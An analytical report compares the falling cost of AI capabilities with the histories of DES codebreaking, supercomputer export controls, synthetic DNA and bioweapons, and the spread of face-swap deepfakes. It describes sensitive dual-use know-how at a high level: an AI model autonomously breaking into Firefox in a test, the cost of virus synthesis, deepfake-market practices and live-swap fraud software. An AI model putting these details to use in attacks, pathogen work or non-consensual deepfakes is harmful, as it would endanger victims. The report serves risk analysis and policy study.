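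### Cheap answers and expensive tasks

Leaked test questions can make prices seem to fall faster than they do. If a test's questions get into the training data, a cheap new model can match an older one's score without matching its ability. Zhu found signs consistent with such leaks in six of the nine tests that could be checked. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of three statistical methods it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price by a third or more. For example, a twofold yearly fall would become about 1.3-fold.

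Hard tasks can also remain expensive after easy ones have become almost free. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, so a person who wants the best result has reason to keep paying more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing a typical new model had stayed level or risen, even as the price of any given score fell. For some models, the software-repair test cost thousands of dollars.

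Cyberattacks show the same contrast. In the November 11, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser without human help in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. The same money would buy 2.5 million answers to science questions at GPT-5.6 Luna's price.

The price of hard tasks falls when cheaper models can do them. AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a comparable open-weight model released five months later, on short cyber tasks that both solved every time. But these were likely the easier tasks, since both models always solved them. On the simulated network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

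It is less clear whether the price of a completed task is falling across the market. Zhu could not establish any decline, but had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The result is too weak to contradict Roodman and Bye.

These prices cover only computation, which is one part of a misuse. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the Firefox test had no victims.

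## Cost curves of older dual-use technologies

Records of AI prices go back only a few years, which is too short to show whether misuse follows once a capability becomes cheap. Codebreaking machines, supercomputers and synthetic DNA have longer records. All three have both peaceful and harmful uses, and experts tried to forecast when cost would no longer keep people from using them.

### Breaking the DES cipher

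IBM and the US National Security Agency developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling messages, in the 1970s. The US government adopted it for sensitive but unclassified information. Unscrambling a message requires the right key, a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Unless DES has a hidden weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one by one, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them.

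This made DES an almost pure compute barrier. The search needs no judgement, and twice as much hardware finds the key in half the time. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, could therefore work out how long the search would take for attackers with different budgets. These are the average times with the fastest hardware they priced for each budget in late 1995:

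| Attacker | Budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key (DES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker with one add-on card | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

The table includes a 40-bit column because US policy generally limited exported mass-market software to keys of that length. Two French graduate students had already recovered such a key in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers.

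The corporate department's $300,000 budget is 30 times the small business's $10,000, but its search is about 4,400 times faster because it can order chips designed for the job, while the small business has to buy programmable chips off the shelf. A steady fall in price can therefore have sudden effects when it makes a better tool affordable.

Blaze and colleagues also assumed that the computing power available for a given price would keep doubling every 18 months, as it roughly had under Moore's law. They therefore forecast that after ten years, an attacker with $10,000 would find a DES key in less than a week instead of 556 days.

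US officials had maintained that reading one message encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES) would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. It cost less than $250,000 and won a public codebreaking contest in 56 hours in July 1998, according to O'Reilly's press release, *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998). The previous record was 39 days, and earlier contests had taken teams of up to 22,000 volunteers with more than 50,000 processors.

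Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) puts the machine's cost at $220,000 and its average search at 4.5 days, so the 56-hour search was partly luck. By the estimates of Blaze and colleagues, $220,000 of custom chips should have needed about four hours, and the same value of off-the-shelf chips about 26 days. The machine's average fell between the two, a reasonable result for a small group's first attempt.

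Critics estimated in the 1970s that a $20 million machine could recover one DES key a day. At EFF's prices, a machine that fast would have cost about $1 million in 1998, a 20-fold fall in 23 years. If the critics' figure had been right and prices had then halved every 18 months, it would have cost about $500. The critics correctly expected the key to become too short, but they probably underestimated the price of the first machine. At least one early figure was therefore less accurate than Dr. Dobb's Journal suggested when it called forecasts from the 1970s onwards "dead-on".

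The 1996 forecast was more accurate. In 2006, researchers at two German universities built COPACOBANA, a machine made of off-the-shelf programmable chips that cost about $10,000 and found a DES key in just under nine days on average. Blaze and colleagues had predicted less than a week. The formula for barrier lifetime also fits reasonably well. If prices halve every 18 months, or fall 1.6-fold a year, a $250,000 machine should cost $10,000 after seven years. It took eight years, and the $10,000 machine was half as fast.

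John Gilmore, who led EFF's project, expected the cost to fall further and suggested that a teenager might build a DES-cracking machine within five years. There is no public record of a teenager doing so by 2003. By 2012 building one was unnecessary, because two security researchers had put a key-recovery tool online. According to WordDisk's *Deep Crack*, the tool let the public recover a DES key in about 24 hours. For people with no hardware, the barrier therefore lasted 14 years after EFF's 1998 demonstration, until the researchers offered the attack as a service.

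It is unclear whether criminals took advantage of DES's weakness to key search. The best-known breaks were contests and demonstrations, and an intelligence agency that read messages this way would have kept it secret. Blaze and colleagues warned that attackers don't need to break encryption when a system has an easier way in, and stealing a password is usually easier than searching for a key.

### How longer keys restored the barrier

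Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the attacker's work. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, one extra bit offsets 18 months of progress. Offsetting 20 years of progress takes 20 / 1.5, or about 14, extra bits. Blaze and colleagues judged that 75 bits would protect data in 1996 against the best-funded attackers, and recommended at least 90 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

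Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes the defender little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer than a DES key. If attackers keep gaining the equivalent of one bit every 18 months, they would need 108 years to overcome that difference, provided that nobody finds a shortcut.

DES remained in use for a surprisingly long time, given how little it cost to use longer keys. Export rules favoured short keys, and Blaze and colleagues pointed out that ciphers, especially standard ones, often stay in use for decades. The US government adopted a successor with keys of at least 128 bits in 2001, three years after EFF's machine and more than two decades after critics first called 56 bits too few.

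Choosing the right key length also requires a guess about the attacker. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* says that an unknown attacker's power is virtually impossible to measure. Instead, it assumes that DES was secure enough for commerce until 1982 and projects forward from the effort needed to break it.

Longer keys protect only new messages. Someone who recorded a DES message in 1990 could read it once searching for the key became affordable, even if the sender had since switched to a stronger cipher.

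### Supercomputer export controls

The US government tried to limit who could buy fast computers because they could help to design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines. Exporters needed a licence to send machines above a set speed to certain countries. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The government repeatedly had to raise the export control limit on high-performance computers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traced the limit's history for Congress. The first row below gives the general definition of a supercomputer, and the others give the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

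| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What else was available |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | By late 1997, many if not most PCs were faster |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | Single chips of 1,300 in 1997 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Single chips of 3,000 to 4,000; linked machines of up to 70,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New desktops of 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling each year. Moore's law would account for only about a hundredfold increase. Much of the rest came from manufacturers putting more processors into each machine. The government based the August 2000 limit on an expected computer with eight processors, and the 2002 limit on one with 32.

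Officials said they raised the limits because they could not control computers that anyone could buy. In testimony in late 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration, which issued the licences, judged it impossible to stop the spread of computers below 4,000 MTOPS. A limit low enough to cover the computers used in weapons design would also have covered PCs sold in corner stores, and factories in Taiwan, Korea and China were making such PCs by the thousand. The bureau expected laptops to reach 2,000 MTOPS within a year. Industry also lobbied for higher limits, arguing that foreign competitors would otherwise take the market.

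*Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US General Accounting Office, called the export control system for computers "ineffective" because a country could get around the limits by linking many slower, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Clusters made from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), two and a half times the limit at the time. Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

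A cluster could not fully replace a supercomputer, though. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. Buyers who used a cluster to get past the compute barrier still faced a skill barrier that a packaged machine would have removed.

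Two years later the auditors criticised the government for raising the limit too soon. The president had justified the 2002 increase by predicting that 32-processor servers from ten named companies would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making such a server. Several had no plans to, because they saw no market. The prediction had come from the industry, and the Commerce Department had not checked it independently. The State Department replied that clusters made control impossible anyway, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that clusters could not match a stand-alone machine.

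It was therefore easy to foresee the general trend, but not when a particular machine would go on sale. An agency that raises a limit in advance needs to know that date, and the companies best able to provide it also profit from a higher limit.

The government also based the limit on the computers available on the market rather than on the uses it feared. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military needs. In a 2000 report, GAO counted 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. A weapons designer needs a fixed capability, so a limit that rises with the best commercial machines eventually stops restricting any computer the designer needs.

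Some American computers reached foreign nuclear weapons and military research sites. Russia acquired 16 IBM computers in breach of export rules and installed them at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, it agreed to move them to a commercial centre. A Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute in 1997 and went back to the United States that November. The chairman of the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services linked such cases to the loosening of export controls announced in October 1995, which had cut individual licences by almost 90%. Other diversions may have gone unnoticed, since American officials still had about 700 inspections left to do in China in early 2002.

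It is harder to say how much the computers helped. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion requires secret data from real tests. The Bureau of Export Administration thought that below 7,000 MTOPS a computer's speed made little difference to weapons design. But a 2001 study for the Department of Energy, which GAO cites, concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers. Both views may be right, because China had test data and experienced designers and so could use the extra speed, while a country with neither could not.

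By 2005 few computer exports still needed a licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce approved 13 applications that fiscal year, worth nearly $4.4 million in total, and refused no computer exports to the group of countries that included China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure designed for newer machines. The president's justification for the control threshold that year again did not fully meet the legal requirements, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The threshold has continued to rise under the new measure, including an increase from 29 to 70 units described in BakerHostetler's *US Department of Commerce Updates the Commerce Control List*.

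### The price of synthetic DNA

Companies make synthetic DNA to match a sequence the customer sends, and charge by the base, the unit of DNA length. Someone who can order a virus's genes may not need a sample of the virus, so falling prices have worried biosecurity specialists since the early 2000s. Many suppliers now screen their orders.

Rob Carlson has tracked the prices of synthesizing and reading DNA since 2000, at first by telephoning people in the business. *DNA synthesis cost data* (Carlson, 2022) lists the price of a synthetic gene as $4 a base in 2003, 20 cents in 2012 and 2 cents in 2017, a 200-fold fall in 14 years, or about 1.5-fold a year. The price of reading DNA fell much faster, by about 31,000-fold between 2003 and 2012 alone.

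The price of writing DNA may have stopped falling. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) checked four suppliers in August 2026 and found advertised prices of 7 to 15 cents a base, with a median of 11 cents. Carlson's figure for 2014 was 15 cents. Carlson's low figures for 2016 and 2017 don't prove that prices have since risen, because they came from surveys and interviews, while BioBricks used advertised prices. From 2003 to the 2026 median, the price fell about 1.2-fold a year.

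Carlson explains why the cost curve for synthetic DNA can flatten. Many suppliers have sold DNA below cost and gone bankrupt, so Carlson expects prices to rise occasionally when the survivors stop losing money or face less competition. Customers also need little synthetic DNA once a design works, because living cells can copy the DNA. Demand therefore grows too slowly to pay for ever larger factories.

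Suppliers make genes by joining short DNA fragments. The 2025 update to Carlson's series, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, reports prices of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for fragments made in bulk on chips. A finished gene costs at least a hundred times as much per base. *On-Chip DNA Assembly via Dielectrophoresis* attributes the high price of genes to joining and purifying, which suppliers have not miniaturised as they have fragment production.

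### Horsepox and the dispute over skill

In 2016 the virologist David Evans told a World Health Organization committee that a team at the University of Alberta had made horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct, from mail-order DNA. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is related to the smallpox virus, which only two laboratories are allowed to keep. Berger (2024), in *Policy Case Study*, gives the reported cost as $100,000 and the time as six months.

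NPR (2018) reported that the $100,000 was roughly what the team paid for the DNA. It did not include the laboratory and staff, which the university already had. Horsepox has about 212,000 bases, so the team paid around 47 cents for each, compared with 3 cents in Carlson's table for that year. The per-base price of an ordinary gene is evidently a poor guide to the price of a large and unusual order.

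Commentators disagreed about how much expertise the work had taken. ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox* described the team as having "little specialized knowledge". The WHO committee's meeting report concluded that the work had not required exceptional skill, money or time. But Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the committee, said the published paper contained things he would not know how to do. Other virologists saw no major technical advance in it.

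These judgements conflict less than they appear to, because they assume different levels of expertise. Work that is routine for a specialist in poxviruses may be beyond an accomplished biologist from another field, and even further beyond a beginner. The experiment showed that DNA prices no longer stopped a specialist, but it did not test how a less experienced team would do.

Even the work's sponsor, Seth Lederman of Tonix Pharmaceuticals, underestimated its chance of success. He told NPR that it had seemed "so unlikely that it would work" that the company may have spent less time than people might expect on its implications. Yet in 2015, a year before Evans's announcement, WHO had convened two groups of experts to consider whether someone could re-create the smallpox virus.

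Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, defended synthesizing horsepox virus as a way to explore new smallpox vaccines. Some critics worried more about routine use of the method than about the paper itself, because if many laboratories made related viruses for vaccines and medicine, many more people would acquire the skills needed to make smallpox. Training people for legitimate work can spread this tacit knowledge even if nobody writes it down.

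### What weapons programmes found difficult

In 2002, Eckard Wimmer's laboratory in New York State announced that it had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, after about three years of work. Newspapers presented the experiment as something terrorists might copy from a published recipe. But Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists work, interviewed the team and reported in *Framing biosecurity* (2008) that an essential part of the experiment relied on techniques that the laboratory had refined for more than a decade, and that newcomers learned by working beside people who had already mastered them.

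In 2003, a year after Wimmer's announcement, another team took two weeks to build the genome of a smaller virus that infects only bacteria. Better methods had cut the time sharply, but the people using them were already among the best in the field.

The history of state weapons programmes supports Vogel's view. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is held by teams as much as by individuals, and is easily lost when people move or stop talking to one another. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took several years to produce an anthrax weapon, even with documents and experienced staff from other sites. Secrecy slowed the work by keeping specialists from learning what colleagues elsewhere had found.

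The American biological weapons programme, which ran from 1943 to 1969, let scientists from different fields work closely together, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits this for some of its success. Even so, the programme did not have a standard weapon for use against people until the early 1950s. A terrorist group would have far less money and even more need for secrecy.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known example of such a group. It was wealthy and had its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody with either. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult then turned to the nerve gas sarin, and in 1995 killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo*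 (2011) and concluded that the group had found chemical weapons easier to develop than biological ones.

Inferring too much from the cult's failure would be risky, because it made a basic mistake about its material that a better-informed group might have avoided. An expert acting alone may also do better than a group of amateurs. The FBI concluded that one government scientist, an anthrax specialist, sent the letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

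### Deskilling and its critics

Deskilling occurs when tools and routines replace skills that once required training. Some argue that kits, automation and standard genetic parts are turning biology from a craft into engineering. Tasks that once earned a doctorate are now undergraduate exercises, and some expect the rest of the field to follow. The biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker set out this argument and the objections to it in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (2011). Tucker thought the technology would be too difficult for most terrorist groups for the time being, but took seriously the possibility that deskilling would gradually change this.

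In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris treated the deskilling of biology as one of several myths. In their view, people had mistaken the field's ambition to make biology easy for an achievement. Student competitions, often cited as evidence of deskilling, depend on university laboratories and close supervision. They also disputed the idea that cheap DNA makes a weapon easy to obtain, since someone with the DNA must still turn it into a working organism and then into something that causes harm.

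Later replies have mostly questioned how permanent tacit knowledge is. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson suggested in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014) that new communication technologies could help spread it. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), arguing that people can put much of this knowledge into words and that AI models can therefore pass it on.

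The historical cases can't settle that dispute, because the state programmes and Aum Shinrikyo all predate online video and AI models that can answer questions in the middle of a task. The cases do show that money and written instructions were not enough at the time. Experiments with beginners are needed to test whether instructions that can respond to their mistakes are enough.

### Which case generative tools resemble

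No publicly known attack has used a virus made from synthetic DNA. As with codebreaking, this may be because would-be attackers had easier options or lacked the skill, or because few people wanted to try.

| | Codebreaking (DES) | Supercomputers | DNA and bioweapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Search about 1.5 times faster a year for $10,000, 1995–2006 | Export limit doubled yearly, 1992–2002 | Price fell 1.5-fold a year to 2017, 1.2-fold to 2026 |
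| Did experts foresee it? | Yes, to within a year or two in 1996 | The trend, but not the dates of particular machines | The trend, but not its slowdown |
| Known misuse | Contests and demonstrations | Machines diverted to weapons sites | None with synthetic viruses |
| What remained difficult | Very little | Running clusters, obtaining test data | Laboratory skill, making and spreading a weapon |
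| Could defenders restore the barrier? | Yes, almost free | Only by slowing sales | Partly, by screening orders |

Running a generative model, like codebreaking, takes little besides computation, but its price is falling much faster than the price of codebreaking did. Even if it fell only fivefold a year, near the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, a cost gap that took eight years to close for DES would close in about two.

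Restricting who gets a model is more like controlling supercomputers. Small and open-weight models, like clusters, give people much of the same ability for less money. A changing market also complicates limits on AI training compute. But unlike a computer, which the United States could get back from China, published weights cannot be recalled.

The skill needed to misuse generative tools has fallen as it did for cracking DES encryption. Building EFF's DES-cracking machine took engineering skill, but using the online service of 2012 took none. Face-swap and undressing apps remove the skill barrier in the same way, and their users don't need a laboratory to carry out the misuse.

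Bioweapons are the better comparison for misuse that requires physical work. Cheap DNA synthesis did not make the laboratory work easy, and a cheap plan from a model won't either unless the model can also teach the hands-on skills.

Codes are the only case where a barrier can be restored with almost no effort. Fixing software vulnerabilities comes closest, but each fix takes work and users have to install it.

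## How face-swap software spread, 2017 to 2026

Face-swap software reached the public through a Reddit forum in late 2017. By April 2020 a free phone app could put a user's face into a ready-made clip, and by 2025 fraudsters were changing their faces during live video calls. This happened mainly because developers began to do once, for everyone, work that each user had previously had to repeat. Better chips were only a small part of the cause.

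### Why one photograph became enough

A face swap has to change whose face appears in a video while keeping the original expression, head position and lighting. The early public tools used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and trained a new one for every pair of people. One part of the network compressed each picture of either person into a short list of numbers. Two other parts, one for each person, learned to turn those numbers back into a picture of that person. Because both people's pictures passed through the same compressing part, the numbers came to represent features common to both faces, such as expression and head position. To make the swap, the software compressed a frame of one person and rebuilt it with the part trained on the other.

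Training a face-swap network required many pictures because the network started with no information about either face. If no picture showed a person laughing in profile, the network had no basis for generating that view. Training could take days even on a strong graphics card, and a new pair of faces meant starting again.

Later tools rely on a network that a developer has already trained on many people, so the user only has to run it. A face-recognition network converts one photograph into numbers that identify the person, and the swapping network uses those numbers to alter the face in each frame. One photograph doesn't show the far side of a face, so the network fills it in based on other people's faces, and unusual angles tend to come out worse.

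In *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* (2020), Tully and Foster, two researchers from the security company FireEye, estimated that training a media generator from scratch took thousands of dollars and weeks or months of work, while fine-tuning a finished one took tens of dollars and less than a day. Their conference slides, *Repurposing Neural Networks* (2020), list nine days on eight data-centre GPUs for the original training of a portrait generator. Tully and Foster adapted that generator to the actor Tom Hanks with a few hundred photographs and less than a day on one GPU, less than one-seventieth of the original chip time. They also adapted a voice cloner on an ordinary laptop. Neither demonstration was a face-swap video, but single-photograph face swapping also relies on a network someone else has trained, and it requires no further training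 by the user.

### From a Reddit forum to a phone

On November 2, 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for putting famous women's faces into pornographic videos. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), an audit by the detection company Deeptrace, describes how the user's code soon appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and how others copied and improved it. Reddit removed the forum in February 2018, after the code had spread.

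By March 2018, a free desktop program had given face-swapping a graphical interface. Schulz (2020), in *The Deepfake iPhone Apps Are Here*, describes how the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose tried it with help from a technologist at the newspaper and an experienced hobbyist. They used several hundred photographs of Roose, more than 400 of one actor and more than 1,800 of another, and rented a server for $85.96. Training took eight hours for one video and ran overnight for another. Roose admitted that the eight-hour video would fool almost nobody.

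Deeptrace's 2019 audit found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the count of 7,964 seven months earlier, and 96% were pornographic. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that most amateur fakes came from eight collections of code on GitHub, all versions of the Reddit user's original. Using this code still took enough data, adjustment and time to put off most amateurs. University laboratories could make much more realistic videos, but some kept their code private.

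People who couldn't run the code could already pay someone else to do it. Ajder and colleagues found one website that needed 250 photographs of the target and two days to produce a video. The cheapest service charged $2.99 a video, and individual makers offered custom face swaps for $30. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that their audit did not check the quality of the results, so it is unclear how good the $2.99 videos were.

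The journalist Timothy B. Lee's $552 test came three months after the audit. In *I created my own deepfake* (Lee, 2019), published by Ars Technica, Lee describes starting as a "neophyte" with a $1,000 budget for cloud computing. Lee wanted to put the face of Data, an android from Star Trek, onto Mark Zuckerberg testifying before Congress. Lee reports cutting several hours of footage down to nine minutes of Data and seven of Zuckerberg, choosing clips with varied angles, expressions and lighting. Training took almost a week on four rented graphics cards. The finished video lasted 38 seconds and had visible flaws around the edges of the face.

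Lee spent six times as much as Roose had 21 months earlier, and trained for days rather than hours. Lee judged the result "fairly convincing", though the Daily Dot disagreed. Spending more on training can usually improve the result somewhat, so the cost of one test depends partly on the quality the maker wanted. Lee's higher bill therefore doesn't mean that face swaps had become more expensive.

Four months later, Schulz made a clip with a free app on a nearly three-year-old iPhone. It took one selfie and about ten minutes, and Schulz considered the result at least as convincing as Roose's. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years in this period, which would have cut Roose's eight hours of training to about four. The rest of the time saved had to come from the software and from giving it an easier task.

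The app did require less of its users, but it worked only with a preset list of mostly harmless clips, and its output tended to look like a blend of two faces. Another app accepted any two pictures, so a user could have made a fake nude with it, but it produced only stills. By 2020, casual users could make a face-swapped clip, but they couldn't yet use a phone to put a chosen person into a chosen video. They did have more options for outsourcing the work. Defense One's *Deepfakes Are Getting Better, Easier to Make, and Cheaper* reported in August 2020 that some marketing firms were selling deepfakes as a service, and that very few checked whether the person shown had agreed.

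### The market for custom videos

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on what face swaps cost and what making them still required. The researchers, from Stanford University and UC San Diego, studied the largest open site for sexual deepfakes, which has since closed. In October and November 2023 they recorded 42,986 videos, posted by 1,880 users and watched more than 1.5 billion times. The site also had a forum where buyers could request videos and makers could offer to produce them.

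Most buyers and makers negotiated in private, but Han and colleagues found 58 posts with usable prices. The average advertised price was $87.50, and about a third were $100 or more. The lowest was $1 for a one-minute video delivered within half an hour, though the seller refused a type of scene in which something often blocks the face. The highest, $1,500, was a moderator's suggested fee for a special-effects professional to work by hand on a film scene too complicated for AI. If the average includes that figure, it accounts for about $26 of the $87.50.

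These prices were low partly because makers had already overcome three obstacles that a beginner would still face. Han and colleagues identified them from 1,229 posts in guides and tutorials:

- **Face images.** Experienced members recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target, with varied angles and expressions. Members freely shared collections for many celebrities. When someone asked for a new collection, however, only 8% of the requests produced a link to a file-sharing site.
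- **Software proficiency.** The main programs were free but complicated. Half of the discussion threads about making sexual deepfake videos concerned troubleshooting. About four in five questions received an answer, typically within hours.
- **Hardware.** A senior member advised beginners to get a graphics card with at least 11 to 12 gigabytes of memory. Some members couldn't afford one, or the electricity to run it, and turned to cloud services.

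The shortage of images protected private individuals more than film stars, whose faces appear in hours of high-quality footage. Still, 271 of the 1,942 people Han and colleagues looked up fell far below the site's own minimum for celebrity. They included 38 Guatemalan newscasters who appeared in more than 300 videos, all posted by two users. One person who has learned the software can target many others, so the number of makers is a poor guide to the number of victims.

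Newer tools that need little data were already weakening the first obstacle. Of the 141 collections of code that forum members linked to, 17 were for these tools, and some of their developers advertised that one photograph was enough. Members praised the results for simple videos but complained about them for complicated ones. New research also reached the forum quickly. Members linked to code from 43 academic papers, including six published in 2023, the year of the study.

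Han and colleagues conclude that the market had split into two tiers. Quick swaps sold for less than about $50, and apps and single-image tools could increasingly supply them. Skilled makers charged more for longer or harder scenes and called their work art. Some of the evidence for this gap in quality came from people with a financial interest, including a moderator who warned buyers against offers of $10 to $50 and also sold videos. There is better evidence that scenes with a hidden or turned face were difficult, because even a company selling face-swap software acknowledged it.

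In either tier, a buyer who pays a maker needs no skill, only a description of the video and perhaps some photographs. The average price was less than a sixth of what Lee spent. Ninety-five per cent of paid requests received a reply, half of those within 16 hours. One buyer asked for a video of someone they described as their partner, and later thanked the maker for delivering it within a week from only a few photographs. One maker can serve many buyers. For example, a single seller replied to 531 requests.

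### Live swaps in fraud

Fraudsters had little use for face swaps in early 2020. In *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, Volkert and Ajder (2020) searched more than 200 dark-web markets, forums and channels and found only one notable seller. They suspected that the public tools weren't good enough for crime, and that criminals didn't want to attract attention by advertising openly. Better methods existed in universities and companies, but outsiders couldn't get them.

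Five years later, some fraudsters were swapping faces in real time. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes scammers who changed their apparent race, facial hair and voice during video calls "with very little effort". They had already deceived elderly people and defeated identity-verification systems. A live swap is harder to make than a recorded one because the software must track and redraw a moving face without pausing. It is also more useful to fraudsters because they can answer questions when a victim asks for a video call as proof of identity.

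The best evidence of what live swapping requires comes from 404 Media, which bought face-swap software in 2026. In its article *HELLO BOSS*, a reporter joins a video call and sees the reporter's own face on a stranger. The swap holds even when the stranger pinches a cheek and covers the nose. The stranger was using a gaming laptop and software marketed to scammers. According to *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), Chongluadao's translated copy of the article, the software cost $1,998 a year, plus $498 for each custom face. The seller asked for three to eight photographs, finished the face the same day and installed the software remotely.

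The seller had apparently built the product largely from open-source tools, including a face-swapping network released for research, so the customer was paying mainly for installation and support. beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, an extract from the same investigation, concludes that this support puts live swaps within reach of "even the least tech-savvy criminals".

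The software still took some care to use well. The result was terrible when a tester whose build differed from the reporter's used it in a dim hotel room, and much better when the tester's face was a closer match. The picture also warped when the tester spread the fingers of one hand in front of the face. A fraudster impersonating a particular person therefore needs a stand-in who resembles that person, good lighting, and the ability to act the part.

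It is harder to establish how much fraud depends on live swaps. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis traced more than $4 million in payments to the seller since October 2023, according to Chongluadao. At the 2026 prices, that would pay for about 1,600 one-year subscriptions with one custom face each. This only roughly indicates the number of customers, since prices may have changed and some people may have renewed, and it does not measure how many victims they deceived. The police department in Washington, whose logo appeared in one of the seller's demonstrations, had received no reports of scammers using deepfakes, though it had warned in November 2025 about people impersonating its officials on video calls.

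Regional figures are even less specific. JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) gives a United Nations estimate of up to $114.1 billion in cybercrime losses across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand in 2025. The UN report identifies deepfakes as a technology that enables large-scale scams, but the total covers every kind of cybercrime. TechRadar's *UN warns massive billion-dollar fraud networks are on the rise* gives an earlier UN figure, a rise of more than 600% in mentions of deepfake-related content, not in frauds, in the first half of 2024. There is good evidence that criminals buy and use live swaps, but it is too weak to support any estimate of the losses.

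### What a face swap required, year by year

The table collects the recorded cases. Blank cells are unknown.

| Year and case | Source material | Hardware | Time | Money | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, desktop program | Hundreds of photos per person | Rented server | 8 hours, or overnight | $85.96 | Two technical helpers |
| 2019, paid websites | 250 photos on one site | None of the buyer's own | 2 days on one site | From $2.99 | Uploading photos |
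| 2019, Lee's video | 16 minutes of footage | Four rented graphics cards | 2 weeks | $552 | A beginner willing to learn |
| 2020, adapted portrait generator (stills) | A few hundred photos | One GPU | Under a day | Tens of dollars | Some technical skill |
| 2020, phone app with preset clips | One selfie | Old phone | 10 minutes | Free | None |
| 2023, high-quality video | 3,000–15,000 images | Card with 11–12 GB | | | Considerable |
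| 2023, single-image tools | One photo | | | | |
| 2023, video from a paid maker | Sometimes a few photos | None of the buyer's own | A week in one case | $87.50 on average | None |
| 2026, live swap | 3–8 photos | Gaming PC | Same day | $2,496 for a year and one face | Seller installs it |

No column falls steadily from top to bottom. In 2023, people who wanted the best videos were still gathering thousands of images, years after a phone app needed only one. The easier tools were used alongside the difficult ones, by people who would accept a worse result.

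### How long the barriers lasted

Public face-swap code appeared nine years after the 2008 method for photographs, but within about two months of the Reddit forum's opening. Paid websites that required no programming existed by September 2019, 22 months after the forum opened, and free phone apps existed by April 2020, 29 months after. The last two gaps are upper limits, because an audit or a journalist's test shows only that a product was already available.

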